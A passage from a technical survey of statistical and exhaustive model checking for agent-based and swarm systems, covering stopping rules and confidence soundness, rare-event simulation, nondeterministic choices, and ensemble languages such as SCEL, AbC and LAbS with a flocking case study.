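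The `reset` operation needs care. If the simulator carries data over from one run to the next, the runs are no longer independent and the statistics no longer apply. Blando and colleagues, who worked with the Python agent-based modelling library Mesa, note that the modeller may have to find and clear every relevant internal data structure by hand.

MultiVeStA estimates expected values, so each run may contribute any number, not only 0 or 1. In the algorithm that Vandin and colleagues give, it simulates a block of runs, 20 by default, and then computes the interval

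mean ± t · s/√n,

where n is the number of runs so far, s is the standard deviation of their results, and t is a constant from the Student's t distribution, close to 2 for 95% confidence. If the interval is wider than the user's target, the tool simulates another block. It applies this rule separately to each time point in a query, so volatile stretches of a simulation receive more runs than calm ones. The target's definition varies between papers. Vandin and colleagues set the full width of the interval, while the Keynes+Schumpeter study sets half the width, and the same number then requires about a quarter as many runs.

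The rule replaces a habit of fixing the number of runs without justification. Vandin and colleagues cite a study of 55 agent-based models in management research, most of which fell short of acceptable statistical quality, mainly because their makers ran too few simulations. For the simulated economy that took 15 days to analyse, the original modellers used 100 runs, but MultiVeStA needed up to 378 to narrow the interval for unemployment to half a percentage point. In the Keynes+Schumpeter study, the average ranged from about 1,450 to about 14,000 runs, depending on the experiment and the quantity measured. Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model*, needed only 30 to 60 runs for one set of comparisons in a model of economic growth, but for some other settings the results varied so much that the analysis never reached its target.

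Each interval also has its own chance of error. Vandin and colleagues estimated unemployment and bankruptcies at 400 time steps, giving 800 intervals at 97.5% confidence. Even if every interval had exactly that confidence, about 20 of the 800 would miss the true value on average. An analyst who wants all 800 to be right at once can divide δ by 800. For probabilities under the Okamoto formula, this less than triples the number of runs, because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

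### When the stated confidence is wrong

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in at least 95% of analyses, whatever the true value is. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if it has this property, and they surveyed the default methods of the statistical model checkers they knew of. Of the eight tools that let the user fix the number of runs when estimating a probability, five used a sound method. In the sequential setting, where the user fixes the margin and the tool determines how many runs to make, only two of ten did, and both used the inefficient Okamoto bound.

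MultiVeStA is among the other eight. It keeps sampling and recomputing the interval until the interval is narrow enough, a scheme that the statisticians Yuan Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins analysed in 1965. They proved that the interval's true confidence approaches the stated level as the target margin shrinks towards zero. For any particular margin, the true confidence may be lower than stated.

Because the same results determine both the estimate and when to stop, the procedure can end too soon. Wu and Kawai (2025) explain in *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* that early results sometimes lie unusually close together by chance, which makes the standard deviation too small and the interval misleadingly narrow.

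The effect is easy to see when each run returns 0 or 1. Suppose a swarm reaches agreement with probability 0.95, and the user wants an estimate within 0.01 of that value. There is a 36% chance that the first 20 runs all succeed, which makes their standard deviation 0 and gives the interval zero width. The algorithm as Vandin and colleagues print it would then stop after one block and report a probability of exactly 1. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same 20 successes runs from 0.83 to 1, which includes the true value but is too wide for the requested precision, so more runs are needed.

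Confidence intervals for expected values can fail in a similar way even when the number of runs is fixed. Budde and colleagues built a small model with an expected reward of 1, all of which comes from an outcome that occurs about once in 1,000 runs. They computed the standard textbook interval from 500 runs at a nominal 95% confidence, and it contained the true value only about 39% of the time. In about 61% of analyses, the rare outcome never appears in the 500 runs, so the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. An analyst estimating the average loss from market crashes could make the same mistake.

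Budde and colleagues chose that model to expose the weakness, but they also tested 44 expected-reward properties of more ordinary models from a standard benchmark collection. They measured how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value. With the Chow-Robbins rule, the average was 93.7%, but 16 of the 44 properties were below 95% by a statistically significant margin, and the lowest was 72%.

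These figures suggest that most published MultiVeStA estimates are probably close to the true values. Quantities such as unemployment differ from run to run, so a block of 20 or 30 runs is unlikely to make them look constant. The risk of error is greatest for probabilities near 0 or 1 and for averages that depend on rare, extreme runs, and safety requirements often involve such quantities.

### Stopping safely

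For probabilities, the simplest remedy is to compute the number of runs before starting. A tool can take this number from the worst case for the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is 9,701 runs for a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, and then compute the interval once, after the runs finish. Budde and colleagues built this into their checker, MODES.

A two-step procedure can save many of those runs. The tool uses a small part of δ to compute a rough interval from a pilot batch, then plans the main batch for the least favourable value in that interval. If the pilot shows that p is above 0.9, about 4,000 further runs are enough for the same margin. Wu and Kawai note that no general rule gives the right pilot size, although a larger pilot is one of the simplest ways to improve reliability.

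Ghiorzi and Tacchella's new tool uses an adaptive sampling procedure by Jianhua Chen. The procedure gave correct coverage in tests by Budde and colleagues, but nobody has fully proved it sound.

Neither remedy above lets the analyst stop whenever the results look good enough, but a confidence sequence does. It is a series of intervals, one after each run, constructed so that with probability at least 1 − δ all of them contain the true value. The analyst can therefore stop after any run without weakening the guarantee.

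A standard confidence interval loses its guarantee if it is recomputed after every run. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that, for some true probabilities, a standard interval recomputed this way indefinitely is certain to exclude the true value at some point. They also found that most earlier checkers for Markov decision processes with unknown probabilities used the whole error allowance again in every round, which invalidates their proofs of correctness.

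One repair is to divide δ among a planned series of checks, but a poor division can keep the margin from shrinking enough. Suppose a tool checks every 20 runs and spends half of δ on the first check, a quarter on the second, and so on. Under the Okamoto bound, the margin then never falls below 0.13, no matter how many runs the tool makes, because the shrinking allowance for each check offsets the gain from additional runs. Kueffner and colleagues show that spacing the checks further and further apart and reducing the allowance more slowly solves this problem. The method still wastes information because successive checks share most of their runs.

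A more efficient construction resembles Wald's test. For every candidate value q of the true probability, the program maintains a ratio that starts at 1:

1. Before each run, it predicts the chance of success from the earlier runs only.
2. After the run, it multiplies the ratio by the probability that the prediction assigned to the actual outcome, divided by the probability of that outcome if q were true.
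3. It discards q for good if the ratio reaches 1/δ.

If q is the true value, the expected value of the ratio stays at 1. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance that such a ratio ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, so the program is unlikely ever to discard the true value. The values it has not discarded form the interval. Unlike Wald's test, which compares two fixed probabilities, this method uses the earlier runs to set one of the two.

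This freedom makes the interval wider, as the 20 straight successes show. Suppose the program predicts success with probability (successes + 1)/(runs + 2), and δ is 0.05. After n straight successes, the ratio for q is 1/((n + 1)qⁿ). By the twentieth run the program has discarded every value below 0.74, so the interval runs from 0.74 to 1. The Clopper-Pearson interval began at 0.83, but its guarantee holds only if the number of runs was fixed at 20 in advance.

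In their experiments, Kueffner and colleagues needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method. This figure is for Markov decision processes, where the checker must learn the probabilities of individual steps, and it also reflects other improvements to the checker. It therefore does not predict the saving for a tool that only counts successful runs. The construction still applies directly to such a tool, because the verdicts on successive runs are also a stream of zeros and ones.

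Expected values are harder to estimate than probabilities. Wu and Kawai recall a classical result that no stopping rule can guarantee an interval of fixed width if the analyst knows only that a quantity's average is finite. A tiny change in the probability of extreme values can shift the average a long way while barely affecting any finite sample. This problem doesn't arise for outcomes recorded as zero or one, because their range is known, or for other quantities if the analyst can state limits for them.

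When outcomes lie between known limits a and b, the Okamoto formula generalises to Hoeffding's inequality, which multiplies the number of runs by (b − a)². For an unemployment rate, which always lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 350,000 runs for the estimate that MultiVeStA reached with at most 378. When Budde and colleagues applied the inequality sequentially to their 44 benchmark properties, 39 of the analyses ran out of time. For a fixed number of runs, they recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the whole distribution of outcomes and gave intervals about 1.7 times narrower on average than Hoeffding's.

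Some methods between those two extremes, such as intervals based on Bernstein's inequality, use the observed variance and remain sound. They need far fewer runs than Hoeffding's inequality when outcomes vary little between runs, as unemployment does. They still require known limits on the outcome, and for a quantity such as total output, which has no obvious ceiling, the analyst has to derive those limits from the rules of the model.

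## What can random sampling not settle?

A margin of one percentage point is precise enough for estimating how often a swarm agrees, but not for checking that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, because an estimate of zero would fall within the margin. More computing can reduce this problem. Sampling has a more fundamental problem with properties that have no time limit and with models that don't assign probabilities to some choices.

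### Rare failures

Suppose an engineer simulates n runs and none fails. If the true probability of failure is p, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. The engineer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound for zero failures, with the whole 5% error allowance on the upper side. The two-sided interval that Budde and colleagues recommend splits the allowance equally, so its upper end is about 3.7/n.

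Supporting a claim that a swarm fails at most once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure. At a minute each, those runs would take 5.7 years on one processor. Estimating the probability takes even more runs than bounding it. If the true value is one in a million, estimating it to within 10% of that value takes about 384 million runs. Some systems need far stronger claims. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) gives a range from 10^−3 to 10^−20 or lower for the failure probabilities of highly reliable systems. Exhaustive checkers have no special difficulty with such small probabilities, but they need a model with few enough states.

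Sampling can do better when a rare failure builds up through stages that are each more likely. Suppose a swarm loses contact with its base only if six relay robots drop out one after another. At each stage the next relay drops out with probability 0.1, and otherwise the swarm recovers and the run ends. The probability of failure is 0.1^6, or one in a million.

Importance sampling simulates an altered model in which failure is more common, then corrects for the alteration. If the engineer raises each relay's dropout probability from 0.1 to 0.5, all six relays drop out in one run in 64. Each failing run then counts as (0.1/0.5)^6 = 0.000064 of a failure, the ratio of its probability in the original model to that in the altered one. The expected result is still 1/64 × 0.000064, or one in a million, but about 24,000 runs give the precision that previously took 384 million.

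The program has to read and change the model's probabilities, so the method does not work with a simulator that it can only reset and step. Choosing the alteration is also hard. In the example, raising every 0.1 to 1 would give the exact answer from a single run, but only because there is one route to failure and the engineer can see it. If there were a second route, also with probability one in a million, and the alteration made it a thousand times rarer, that route would almost certainly never appear in 24,000 runs. The estimate would then be half the true value, with a misleadingly narrow interval.

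Importance splitting leaves the model's probabilities alone and spends more runs on the states that lie closer to failure. One version, fixed effort, works as follows:

1. Start 1,000 runs. Each ends when the first relay drops out or the swarm recovers. Save the state of every run that lost a relay, which will be about 100 of them.
2. Start 1,000 new runs from those saved states, and save the states of those that lose a second relay.
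3. Continue in the same way up to the sixth relay.
4. Multiply the six fractions of runs that moved on.

If the six counts are 104, 97, 101, 95, 108 and 99, the estimate is 1.03 × 10^−6. The procedure uses 6,000 short runs and has a typical error of about 23%. Plain sampling needs about 18.5 million runs to reach the same error, and 6,000 plain runs would most likely contain no failure. The 23% assumes that every saved state is equally likely to lead to failure. In a real ensemble, some would be much more likely to do so than others, and the error would be larger.

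Importance splitting needs a simulator that can save a state and resume from it, and an importance function that scores how close each state is to failure. Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient statistical model checker for nondeterminism and rare events*, stress that a poor score slows the method but does not make its estimates wrong on average. According to *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015), useful confidence intervals exist for splitting, unlike for importance sampling. However, the intervals in the checker MODES rely on the normal approximation, so the previous section's doubts about soundness apply to them.

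A score that records only which parts are working can also give the same value to states at very different distances from failure. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) gives the example of a system that fails only if its backup power supply is already down when the mains fails. The backup lasts between 9.8 and 12 time units and takes at most 0.1 to repair, and the mains lasts between 18 and 20. The quickest way for the system to fail is for the backup to break, be repaired, and break again just before the mains fails. With the same parts working, the system can be four events from failure if the mains is due to fail at 19.9, but is at least 14 events away if the mains is due to fail at 18.4, because the backup cannot break twice in time.

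In *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025), Dengler, Budde and colleagues therefore built the timers into the score. The 2026 study tested refinements of this idea on three models with failure probabilities between 1.7 × 10^−8 and 5.2 × 10^−7. After 20 minutes on the largest model, one of the refined scores typically gave an interval extending 47% of the true value on each side. This is a rough estimate, but plain simulation would need hundreds of millions of runs to match it.

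Importance splitting is hard to apply to emergent failures because someone has to score how close a state is to failure before knowing how the failure comes about. For a swarm that must stay connected, a natural score is the number of radio links it can lose before it disconnects. There is no equally obvious score for how close a simulated market is to a crash. MODES can construct a score automatically by searching backwards from the failure, one component at a time, but only if every basic condition in the failure formula refers to a single component. This allows "robot 3 has no power" but not "robots 3 and 7 are out of range", which compares two robots. Conditions that compare components are common in properties of a whole ensemble.

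### Properties without a time limit

The swarm formula had a limit of 60 steps, so every run produced a verdict. Without the limit, a swarm that has not agreed by step 10,000 may still agree later. Stopping every run there underestimates the probability of "eventually" properties and overestimates the probability of "always" properties.

A run can safely stop once its verdict cannot change. In a finite Markov chain, every run eventually enters a bottom strongly connected component, which is a set of states that it never leaves and in which every state can be reached from every other. If the swarm does not agree in any of these states, the verdict is "never".

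It is hard to tell whether a run has entered a lasting regime. A run that has circled among the same twenty states for an hour may be trapped there, or it may have missed a very unlikely exit. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, showed that a lower bound on the chain's smallest transition probability is enough to decide with a stated confidence. Suppose no possible step has a probability below 0.01. If the set had an exit, at least one of its states would lead out with probability 0.01 or more, and the chance that 500 visits to that state all missed the exit would be at most 0.99^500, about 0.7%. The run can therefore stop once it has visited every state in the set about 500 times. An earlier method used the same probability and the number of states to fix the run length in advance. For a chain of ten states, its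 formula gives 100^10 steps.

*The Bouquet Algorithm for Model Checking Unbounded Until* (2019) describes two other methods, one that requires the size of the model and another that requires an eigenvalue of its transition matrix, which is related to how quickly the chain settles. Daca and colleagues note that computing this eigenvalue is as hard as the original verification problem.

The smallest transition probability is a serious obstacle for ensembles. If 100 robots each change mode independently with probability 0.01 per step, the least likely joint step has probability 10^−200, and no run will be long enough. Models in which one agent moves at a time are easier. On Schelling's board, if each step moves one random unhappy counter to one random empty square, every possible step has a probability of at least about one in 10,000. Reaching 99% confidence then takes about 45,000 visits to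 each state, which is practical only for small regimes.

Some regimes can be identified without counting. For example, a board on which every counter is content never changes, and a simulator can detect this immediately. Budde and colleagues, in their work on sound methods, assume that every regime without a goal state is a single unchanging state, as in most standard benchmark models. Detecting larger regimes requires storing the visited states, so the method loses the advantage of using almost no memory.

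A long-run property is the share of time a system spends in some condition once the effects of its starting position have worn off. Analysts often estimate it by simulating one long run, discarding the beginning, and averaging the rest. This works when the system has a single lasting regime. Suppose a swarm settles permanently at 90% support for opinion A in six runs out of ten, and at 10% in the others. One long run then gives 0.9 or 0.1, with a narrow confidence interval around it. Averaging over many runs gives about 0.58, a level at which the swarm never settles. It is more useful to report the probability of ending in each regime and the average within each.

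Regimes that last a long time without being permanent are harder to detect. If a swarm switches between two regimes about once in a million steps, a run of 100,000 steps has a 90% chance of never switching. The test that Vandin and colleagues use compares one long run with many separate ones. If all the runs start from the same position, the test can pass simply because most of them stay in the same regime. Starting from very different positions helps if the analyst can think of one that leads to the other regime.

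Legay and Delahaye mention perfect simulation, which removes the need to guess how long to wait before sampling. In its usual form, the program simulates copies of the system from every possible state at some past time, using the same random numbers for all of them. It moves the start further back until all the copies have merged by the present. Their common state is then an exact sample of the long-run behaviour. However, copies in permanently separate regimes never merge, and slow switching between regimes delays merging.

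### Choices without a probability

When a model leaves a choice open, a simulator still has to pick an option. Many tools, including UPPAAL SMC and PRISM's simulator, pick at random. Budde and colleagues warn in their 2020 paper on MODES that random choices guarantee only that the result lies between the lowest and highest possible probabilities.

When a model leaves choices unspecified, the probability of failure can range from 0 to 1 depending on how those choices are made. Suppose that ten times during a mission, a robot with a weak battery and another robot request the same charging dock at the same moment, and the model does not specify which one gets it. If the weak robot loses all ten contests, its battery dies and the swarm loses contact with its base. If the simulation picks the winner at random with equal probability each time, this happens with probability (1/2)^10, or one in 1,024,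 so the estimated failure rate is about 0.1%. But failure is certain if the dock always serves the other robot first, and impossible if it always serves the weak robot first. More runs narrow the interval around 0.1%, but they don't show how the failure rate changes when the dock follows a different rule.

Making a model's choices at random doesn't distort the result if every way of choosing leads to the same probability, but it is misleading when an opponent makes the choices. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a virus that spreads through a computer network. Each machine has a definite probability of infection if the virus moves at random, but that probability may be close to one for some machines if the virus can choose its next target to get past a protective layer.

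An exhaustive checker finds the worst case by changing the equations for a Markov chain. In each state it takes the largest value over the available actions a:

x(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′).

This again has one unknown per state. A simulator could instead try particular policies, but a policy is a table with one entry per state, so a large model's policy is too big to store.

Lightweight strategy sampling ("strategy" is another word for policy) avoids storing the table. Legay and colleagues introduced it in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013). It works as follows:

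1. Draw a random number, typically of 32 bits, to stand for one policy.
2. Simulate a run. Whenever the model leaves a choice open, combine the number with the current state and put the result through a hash function, which scrambles its input but always gives the same output for the same input. Use the output to select one of the options.
3. Simulate more runs with the same number and estimate how often this policy leads to failure.
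4. Repeat for many numbers, and keep the highest and lowest estimates.

The same number always gives the same choice in the same state, so it works as a complete policy without taking up more memory. In the dock example, one policy in 1,024 causes the failure. A sample of 3,000 policies has about a 95% chance of including it, and that policy then fails in every run.

Finding a bad policy is itself a rare event, though. With 20 contests instead of ten, only one policy in a million is fatal. The 3/n rule applies here too: if 3,000 random policies all prove harmless, the analyst can conclude only that fewer than about 0.1% of policies are harmful. An opponent who gets to pick the policy could still pick one of those.

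D'Argenio and colleagues' 2014 algorithm tries many policies briefly, discards the worse half, gives their share of the runs to the rest, and repeats. For a margin and error probability of 0.01 each, their formula implies that this takes less than 1/1,500 as many runs as testing every policy in full.

The result is still only a lower bound on the worst case. The system could follow any of the sampled policies, so if one fails in 40% of runs, the worst-case failure rate is at least 40%, apart from statistical error. An unsampled policy might be worse, and the stated confidence covers only the policies in the sample. Sampling can therefore refute a claim that a system is safe under every policy, but cannot prove it. The 32-bit numbers also limit which policies can be sampled, because a model with 33 two-way choices already has more policies than there are numbers.

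### Several goals at once

An engineer often wants to balance several goals, such as finishing a mission quickly and saving battery power. The best available compromises form a Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, estimate all the goals from the same runs for each sampled policy, which gives a box of plausible values. They then join the most pessimistic corners of the boxes into a front. With the stated confidence, the system can achieve every point on that front, and the true front may be better.

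The tests of the method covered 40 versions of 15 models, with fewer than 10,000 policies in each experiment. The last column below gives the factor by which the values on the method's front would need to improve to cover the true front, with 1 being perfect.

| Test model | States | Exhaustive checker | Sampling | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree, two goals | 2,560 | 1 second | 1.5–13 seconds | 1.01–1.08 |
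| Deep-sea treasure, medium | 532,000 | 3.8 minutes | 2.4–22 seconds | 1.35–1.71 |
| Deep-sea treasure, large | 26.1 million | over 1 hour | 2.5–28 seconds | 1.71–3.08 |
| Energy-aware scheduling | 409,000 | 7.6 seconds | 5.7–13 seconds | 6.84–20.3 |
| Breakable bottles, large | 40.6 million | over 1 hour | 9.8–28 seconds | 43.5–117 |
| Resource gathering | 3,460 | 0.1 seconds | over 10 minutes | none |

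The number of states is a poor guide to how well sampling works. Sampling failed on the tiny resource gathering model, but it took seconds to give a usable answer on the large treasure model, which was too big for the exhaustive checker. How many of the possible policies are good matters more. Trying many policies briefly usually worked better than testing a few thoroughly, and 3,333 policies with 30 runs each was the best of the three settings in most comparisons. On one model, repeating the experiment with a different random set of policies gave a noticeably different front.

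These test models mostly have a single decision-maker. In an ensemble, serious harm may depend on many agents each making a particular choice, as with the ten dock decisions, and each additional choice required makes such policies rarer in a random sample. Methods that learn from earlier runs can steer towards these policies, but according to Budde and colleagues' 2020 paper, they have to store decisions for the states they visit.

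An upper bound on the worst case has to cover every policy. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri, 2026) gives a way to compute one for models with random timers, such as repair times. The method divides each timer's range into intervals. Chance selects the interval, and an imaginary opponent then selects the exact time within it. For a delay between 0 and 5, for instance, chance might decide only whether it falls in the lower or upper half. The opponent can produce any delay that chance could have produced, so the highest failure probability in the new model is at least as high as in the original. Narrower intervals give a tighter bound but a larger model. The prototype handles models of reasonable size, and its upper bound could be paired with the lower bound from sampled policies to enclose the worst case. But it has to build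 the model's full set of states, which sampling avoids.

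## How do ensemble-based languages describe collectives, and how are their programs checked?

Random sampling can expose a bad policy but cannot rule one out. Ruling one out requires a model from which a program can work out every possible next step, and ensemble-based languages provide such models. The designer writes a short program for each kind of agent, in a language whose formal definition fixes exactly what can happen next in any state. Tools can then simulate the ensemble or search its behaviour exhaustively from the same programs. Popular simulation languages lack such a definition. In *Modelling Flocks of Birds and Colonies of Ants from the Bottom Up*, De Nicola, Di Stefano and colleagues write that they know of no formal verification of models written in NetLogo, a widely used language for agent-based simulation, and that they think its lack of a formal definition would hinder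 verification.

Most of these languages describe only the members of an ensemble, and the behaviour of the whole follows from them. In *Software Engineering for Collective Cyber-Physical Ecosystems*, Casadei, Damiani and colleagues (2024) call predicting that behaviour the local-to-global problem. The usual solution is to run the system and see what happens, which a checker does more thoroughly.

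### Sending a message to a condition

A conventional program sends a message to a name, a network address or an agreed channel. In a swarm, the right recipient depends on which agents are nearby, free and well charged at that moment. Ensemble-based languages therefore use attribute-based communication. Each component, which may be a robot, a vehicle or a piece of software, publishes attributes such as its position and battery level. The sender attaches a condition to its message, and the components that satisfy the condition when the message is sent receive it and form the ensemble. Nobody keeps a list of members, and a component joins or leaves when its attributes change.

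Here is a robot that asks for help when its battery runs low:

```
component Robot
  attributes: id, position, battery, status = "working"

  when battery < 20 and status = "working":
    status := "waiting"
    send help(id, position)
      to every r where r.battery > 50 and distance(r, self) <= 10

  on receiving help(who, place), if status = "working":
    status := "helping"
    send coming(id) to every r where r.id = who
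    go to place
```

Suppose robot 3's battery drops to 19% while three working robots are within 10 metres, with batteries at 80%, 51% and 50%. The message reaches the first two, and both set off, although one would have been enough. If no robot qualifies, the message reaches none. Robot 3 is then "waiting" and never sends the message again, because its first rule applies only to a working robot.

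A simulation of thirty well-charged robots might never show this second fault. An exhaustive checker can look for it by testing a formula such as "always, if robot 3 is waiting, then eventually some robot is helping it". The checker needs only two robots to find a counterexample, a run in which both have low batteries.

### Six ways to write an ensemble

SCEL, the Software Component Ensemble Language, came out of the ASCENS project. *The SCEL Language* (De Nicola, Latella and colleagues, 2015) defines a component as having four parts: an interface that publishes its attributes, a store of knowledge about itself and its surroundings, policies that regulate its interactions and can trigger adaptations, and a process that carries out actions. The main actions are `put`, which adds an item to a knowledge store, `get`, which removes one, and `qry`, which reads one. Each action has a target, which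 can be the component itself, a named component or a condition. Robot 3's request is a `put` whose target is "battery above 50 and within 10 metres". *A Categorial and Sheaf-Theoretic Semantics for Autonomic Component Ensembles* (2026) explains that SCEL has no command for creating an ensemble. A robot therefore joins the low-battery ensemble when its battery level crosses the threshold.

The standard SCEL example is a swarm that searches a disaster area for victims. A robot begins as an explorer, becomes a rescuer when it finds a victim, and becomes a helper when it receives a victim's position from another robot. If its battery runs low while exploring, it goes to recharge. The designers put the search behaviour in the process and the rules for reacting to changed conditions in the policies, so they can change the conditions for ending a search without editing the search code.

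De Nicola, Latella and colleagues describe three ways to check SCEL programs. The first translates the program for SPIN, an exhaustive checker that requires a fixed number of components and a finite range of data. The second uses Maude, which executes rewriting logic. In this logic, a state is a structured expression, and each rule replaces one part of the expression with another. SCEL is defined by a list of rules about what a component may do next, so researchers could enter the definition into Maude almost directly and obtain an interpreter. MultiVeStA can then draw random runs from the interpreter and estimate probabilities. The third runs the program in jRESP, SCEL's Java runtime environment, which includes a simulator. SCEL does not specify how long actions take, so a variant called StocS adds random durations.

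DEECo, developed at Charles University in Prague as part of the same project, takes communication out of the components. A DEECo component has knowledge and processes, and its processes read and write only its own knowledge. The designer declares the ensembles separately:

```
ensemble HelpNearby, every 2 seconds
  coordinator: robot a      members: robots b
  membership:  a.battery < 20 and b.battery > 50
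               and distance(a, b) <= 10
  exchange:    b.task := ("help", a.position)
```

The runtime system evaluates the membership condition and copies the data every two seconds. If a robot's request finds no match, the system tries again two seconds later, but every component acts on copies that may be out of date. DEECo has a Java implementation, jDEECo, and engineers can explore its programs with Java PathFinder, a model checker that executes Java code and tries different orders for its concurrent parts.

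Helena, which Rolf Hennicker and Annabelle Klarl developed at LMU Munich, is built around roles. An ensemble type lists the roles, how many components may fill each, and which role may send which message to which. A designer could allow one Asker and at most one Helper, which prevents two robots from answering the same call. One component can play several roles at once in different ensembles. Helena's developers translate specifications into SPIN's input language. With Martin Wirsing, they proved for a simplified version of Helena that the translation preserves the truth of temporal formulas that do not use "next". They had to exclude "next" because one step in Helena can become several steps in SPIN.

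AbC is a minimal calculus, a language with as few constructs as possible so that people can prove things about it. In the version that Abd Alrahman, De Nicola and Loreti present in *Programming Interactions in Collective Adaptive Systems by Relying on Attribute-based Communication*, the sender sets a condition on who may receive a message, and the receiver sets a condition on which messages and senders it accepts. A component can send without waiting, even if no other component is ready to receive, but it must wait to receive a message.

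*Provably correct implementation of the AbC calculus* (De Nicola, Duong and Loreti, 2021) gives a small example in which a group of components finds the largest number that any of them holds. Each component holds a number and a flag that starts as true. While its flag is true, it may announce its number once to all the others. When it receives a number at least as large as its own, it sets its flag to false. Three components holding 1, 2 and 3 need one message if 3 goes first and three messages if they go in ascending order. In every order, only the component holding 3 still has a true flag at the end.

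This is a small example of an emergent property, because no component compares all the numbers. Researchers check such AbC systems in two main ways. One tool translates them into state machines for UMC, an exhaustive checker. De Nicola and Inverso instead translate them into sequential C programs so existing C checkers can analyse them (*Verifying AbC Specifications via Emulation*, 2020).

CARMA, from the QUANTICOL project, adds rates and probabilities. Every action takes a random time, and a separate description of the environment determines how fast actions happen and how likely a message is to arrive. If each eligible robot receives a request with probability 0.8, independently of the others, a request to three eligible robots reaches none of them with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. In AbC, a component that is ready to receive and satisfies both conditions always gets the message. A CARMA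 model is a continuous-time Markov chain, so every choice has a probability and statistical model checking applies directly. The designer has to supply all the rates and probabilities, and the results depend on them.

LAbS (Language with Attribute-based Stigmergies), a more recent language, focuses on information that spreads slowly. Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in the environment, as when ants follow each other's scent trails. In LAbS, each agent can keep its own copy of a shared table with timestamped entries. When an agent changes an entry, the new value passes to agents that satisfy a condition, such as being within radio range, and they pass it on. An agent that receives two versions keeps the newer one. Robot 3's call for help could therefore reach a robot far outside its radio range, but only after several steps, and until then the distant robot would act on old information.

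LAbS also lets agents read each other's attributes directly and share variables that every agent sees immediately. The published flock and ant models use these features instead of the slowly spreading table.

### Turning an ensemble into a sequential program

SLiVER, the checking tool for LAbS, uses a method that Di Stefano, De Nicola and Inverso (2021), in *Verification of Distributed Systems via Sequential Emulation*, call sequential emulation. It converts a system of many concurrent agents into one program that performs their actions one at a time:

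```
for (step = 0; step < B; step++) {
    pick an agent;
    pick any action it can take now, and perform it;
}
assert(property);
```

The word "pick" stands for a nondeterministic choice, and a checker has to consider every option. The program does not list the possible orders of actions, so its length grows only linearly with the number of actions in the specification. Checking a system of many agents then becomes checking a C program, and engineers have decades of tools for that.

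In bounded model checking, one of those techniques, the tool unrolls the loop B times and converts the result into a single logical formula, which can be satisfied only if some run of that length violates the property. A solver then searches for values that satisfy the formula. If it finds some, they describe a counterexample, which SLiVER translates back into LAbS terms. If it proves that none exist, the property holds for every run of B steps, though longer runs may still violate it.

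For runs of unlimited length, SLiVER can instead translate a system into the input language of CADP, a set of verification tools. The tool's page, *SLiVER*, describes this as analysis of the full state space, which works only if the number of states is manageable. *Combining SLiVER with CADP to Analyze Multi-agent Systems* explains that the developers designed this approach so that users don't need to know CADP.

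Di Stefano and colleagues tried many C tools on models of flocks, simple communication protocols and agents that arrange themselves into patterns. For every system, at least one tool reached a verdict, and no two tools contradicted each other. One system was a complex flocking model that, as far as they knew, researchers had previously only simulated or partly explored.

SLiVER can also produce random simulations from the same translation. It fixes most of the choices at random and uses the solver to find a run consistent with them, though the solver may override some if no run fits. LAbS models do not assign probabilities to their choices, so a figure such as "84% of runs" describes only what this procedure tends to generate.

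De Nicola and colleagues have published four LAbS studies of birds and ants that together show what the tool can handle:

| Model | Agents | Simulated | Checked exhaustively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock attacked by a predator | 29 birds, 1 predator | 1,000 runs for each permitted spread | No |
| Ants choosing between two paths | 10 to 25 | 1,000 runs for each setting | Yes, and the property failed |
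| Ants foraging on a grid | 10 | 200 runs | Yes, and the property failed |
| Ants colliding on a bar | 6 | No | Yes, and the checker established the order of events |

Only the foraging study reports running times. In the flock and foraging studies, the agents act in strict rotation, each taking one action per round. An exhaustive check under that rule covers every choice the agents can make, but not every order in which real agents might act.

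### A flock under attack

De Nicola and colleagues built the flock in stages. In the first version, each bird keeps its own fixed heading and ignores the others. In the second, it copies the heading of another bird that it picks nondeterministically. The birds then fly in similar directions but do not come together, so the next version makes each bird steer towards the place where its chosen neighbour will soon be. In simulations of that version, birds that steered towards a stray bird pulled the flock apart. In the final version, birds ignore any bird more than 32 squares from all the others, avoid occupied squares, and turn away from a predator that comes within 32 squares.

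In the experiment, the 29 birds start at random positions in a small 20-by-20-square area, and the predator flies diagonally through it. A run lasts 600 steps, so each of the 30 agents acts 20 times. The predator moves three squares along each axis each time it acts, which is enough to cross the starting area and leave it. The property holds if no two birds are more than k squares apart after 600 steps, adding horizontal and vertical distance.

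The share of runs that satisfied the property fell sharply as k became smaller, partly because 29 birds on separate squares cannot all be within six squares of each other. The formula constrains only the final moment, so a flock that never scattered would satisfy it. De Nicola and colleagues instead show the scattering and regrouping in pictures of an individual run. A formula for both would have to require that the spread first rises above one value and later falls below another.

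Somebody else has reproduced the main result without SLiVER by rewriting the model in Python. With 100 birds and 600 actions per agent, the flock regrouped in all ten runs. This is compatible with a true success rate as low as 69% at 95% confidence, but its agreement with the original result suggests that the regrouping does not come from how SLiVER chooses runs. Nobody has proved that this flock always regroups, and De Nicola and colleagues list both exhaustive and statistical model checking as future work.

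### Ants that find the short path

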